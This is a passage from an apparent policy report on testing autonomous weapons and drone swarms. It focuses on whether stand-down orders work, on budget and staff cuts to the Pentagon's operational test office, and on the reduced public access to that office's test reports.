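A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. This rule is useful for stand-downs because a new transition can be dangerous even if each state passes its own test. For example, an update might let a munition go straight from "locked after losing contact" to "cleared to attack". The Patriot launchers that fired as soon as they came off standby had this kind of problem.

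The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, but it sets no failure rate or number of trials. Instead, it assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The directive also requires tests to show that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast correction leaves little time to replace the old test evidence. If an army changed its recognition software within 24 hours, as the British kit allows, it would need to run one trial every 29 seconds to complete 2,995 new ones in the same period. Most of the retesting would have to be automated, and the directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

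### The office that checks the tests

Much of this depends on the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether American weapons work in realistic conditions. The office approves test plans for major weapons and decides which data the Pentagon must collect after the first operational tests. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt.

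The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027 (Department of War, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2026). A draft bill released in June by the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide $127.4 million, still a 62% cut.

Congress had not settled the matter by early December. Senate appropriators released their own defence bill on 16 November, but it was a proposal, and temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a growing risk that the Pentagon would run on temporary funding all year. That might delay the cut, because temporary funding usually continues the previous year's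 spending.

The office has already lost many of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Testing continues because the armed services also have their own test teams, but the cuts leave fewer people outside a service who can question its results.

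GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the office's authorised civilian positions. Across all areas, they fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. (Other accounts of the same audit put the starting figure at 126.) The recovery was uneven:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
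| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Air and land warfare, where many drone swarms would probably belong, had recovered least. The office's staff also reported gaps in their electronic warfare expertise, which they would need to judge whether a stop order gets through jamming.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office could easily miss drone projects that take this route. The auditors found a greater risk of undocumented weaknesses, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

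Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, but Senator Elizabeth Warren and her co-signatory argue in a letter that the Pentagon is not doing so (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They are political opponents of the cuts, but the audit supports their main complaint that the office can oversee less than before.

The public can also see less of what the office finds. On 30 July 2026, it moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a restricted network. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible for a stand-down mechanism, because an enemy could exploit a published weakness. But the Pentagon could publish how many trials it ran and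 how many failed without explaining how to cause a failure.

### What military trials have reported

The public accounts of the main swarm and drone trials described earlier concentrate on searching, coordinating and attacking, and none reports how often a stand-down worked. They cover OFFSET, Auterion's live-fire test in Florida, the ALMA munition, the British Army test bed, Lockheed Martin's CARI drone wall, and the trials at Fort Knox and Grafenwöhr.

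The ALMA pilot had the chance to intervene, but that is no evidence that the drone would have responded. The Fort Knox rule that a human must approve attacks does not show that anyone could cancel one. CARI comes closest to a published fault test because two of its drones lost connectivity, but it tested continued operation rather than a stand-down. Armies may have tested stand-downs in these trials without publishing the results, and other trials may have reported stand-down results.

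A useful result would include the number of stand-downs attempted, the fault behind each, the time from the fault to the lock, and the number of swarm members that failed to lock. The nearest public equivalents are accidents at drone light shows. In Sydney, the stop order made most of the fleet hover, which is encouraging. But all of the roughly 1,000 drones received the same order in the same conditions, so the accident is closer to one trial than to 1,000 for estimating how often a stop order fails.
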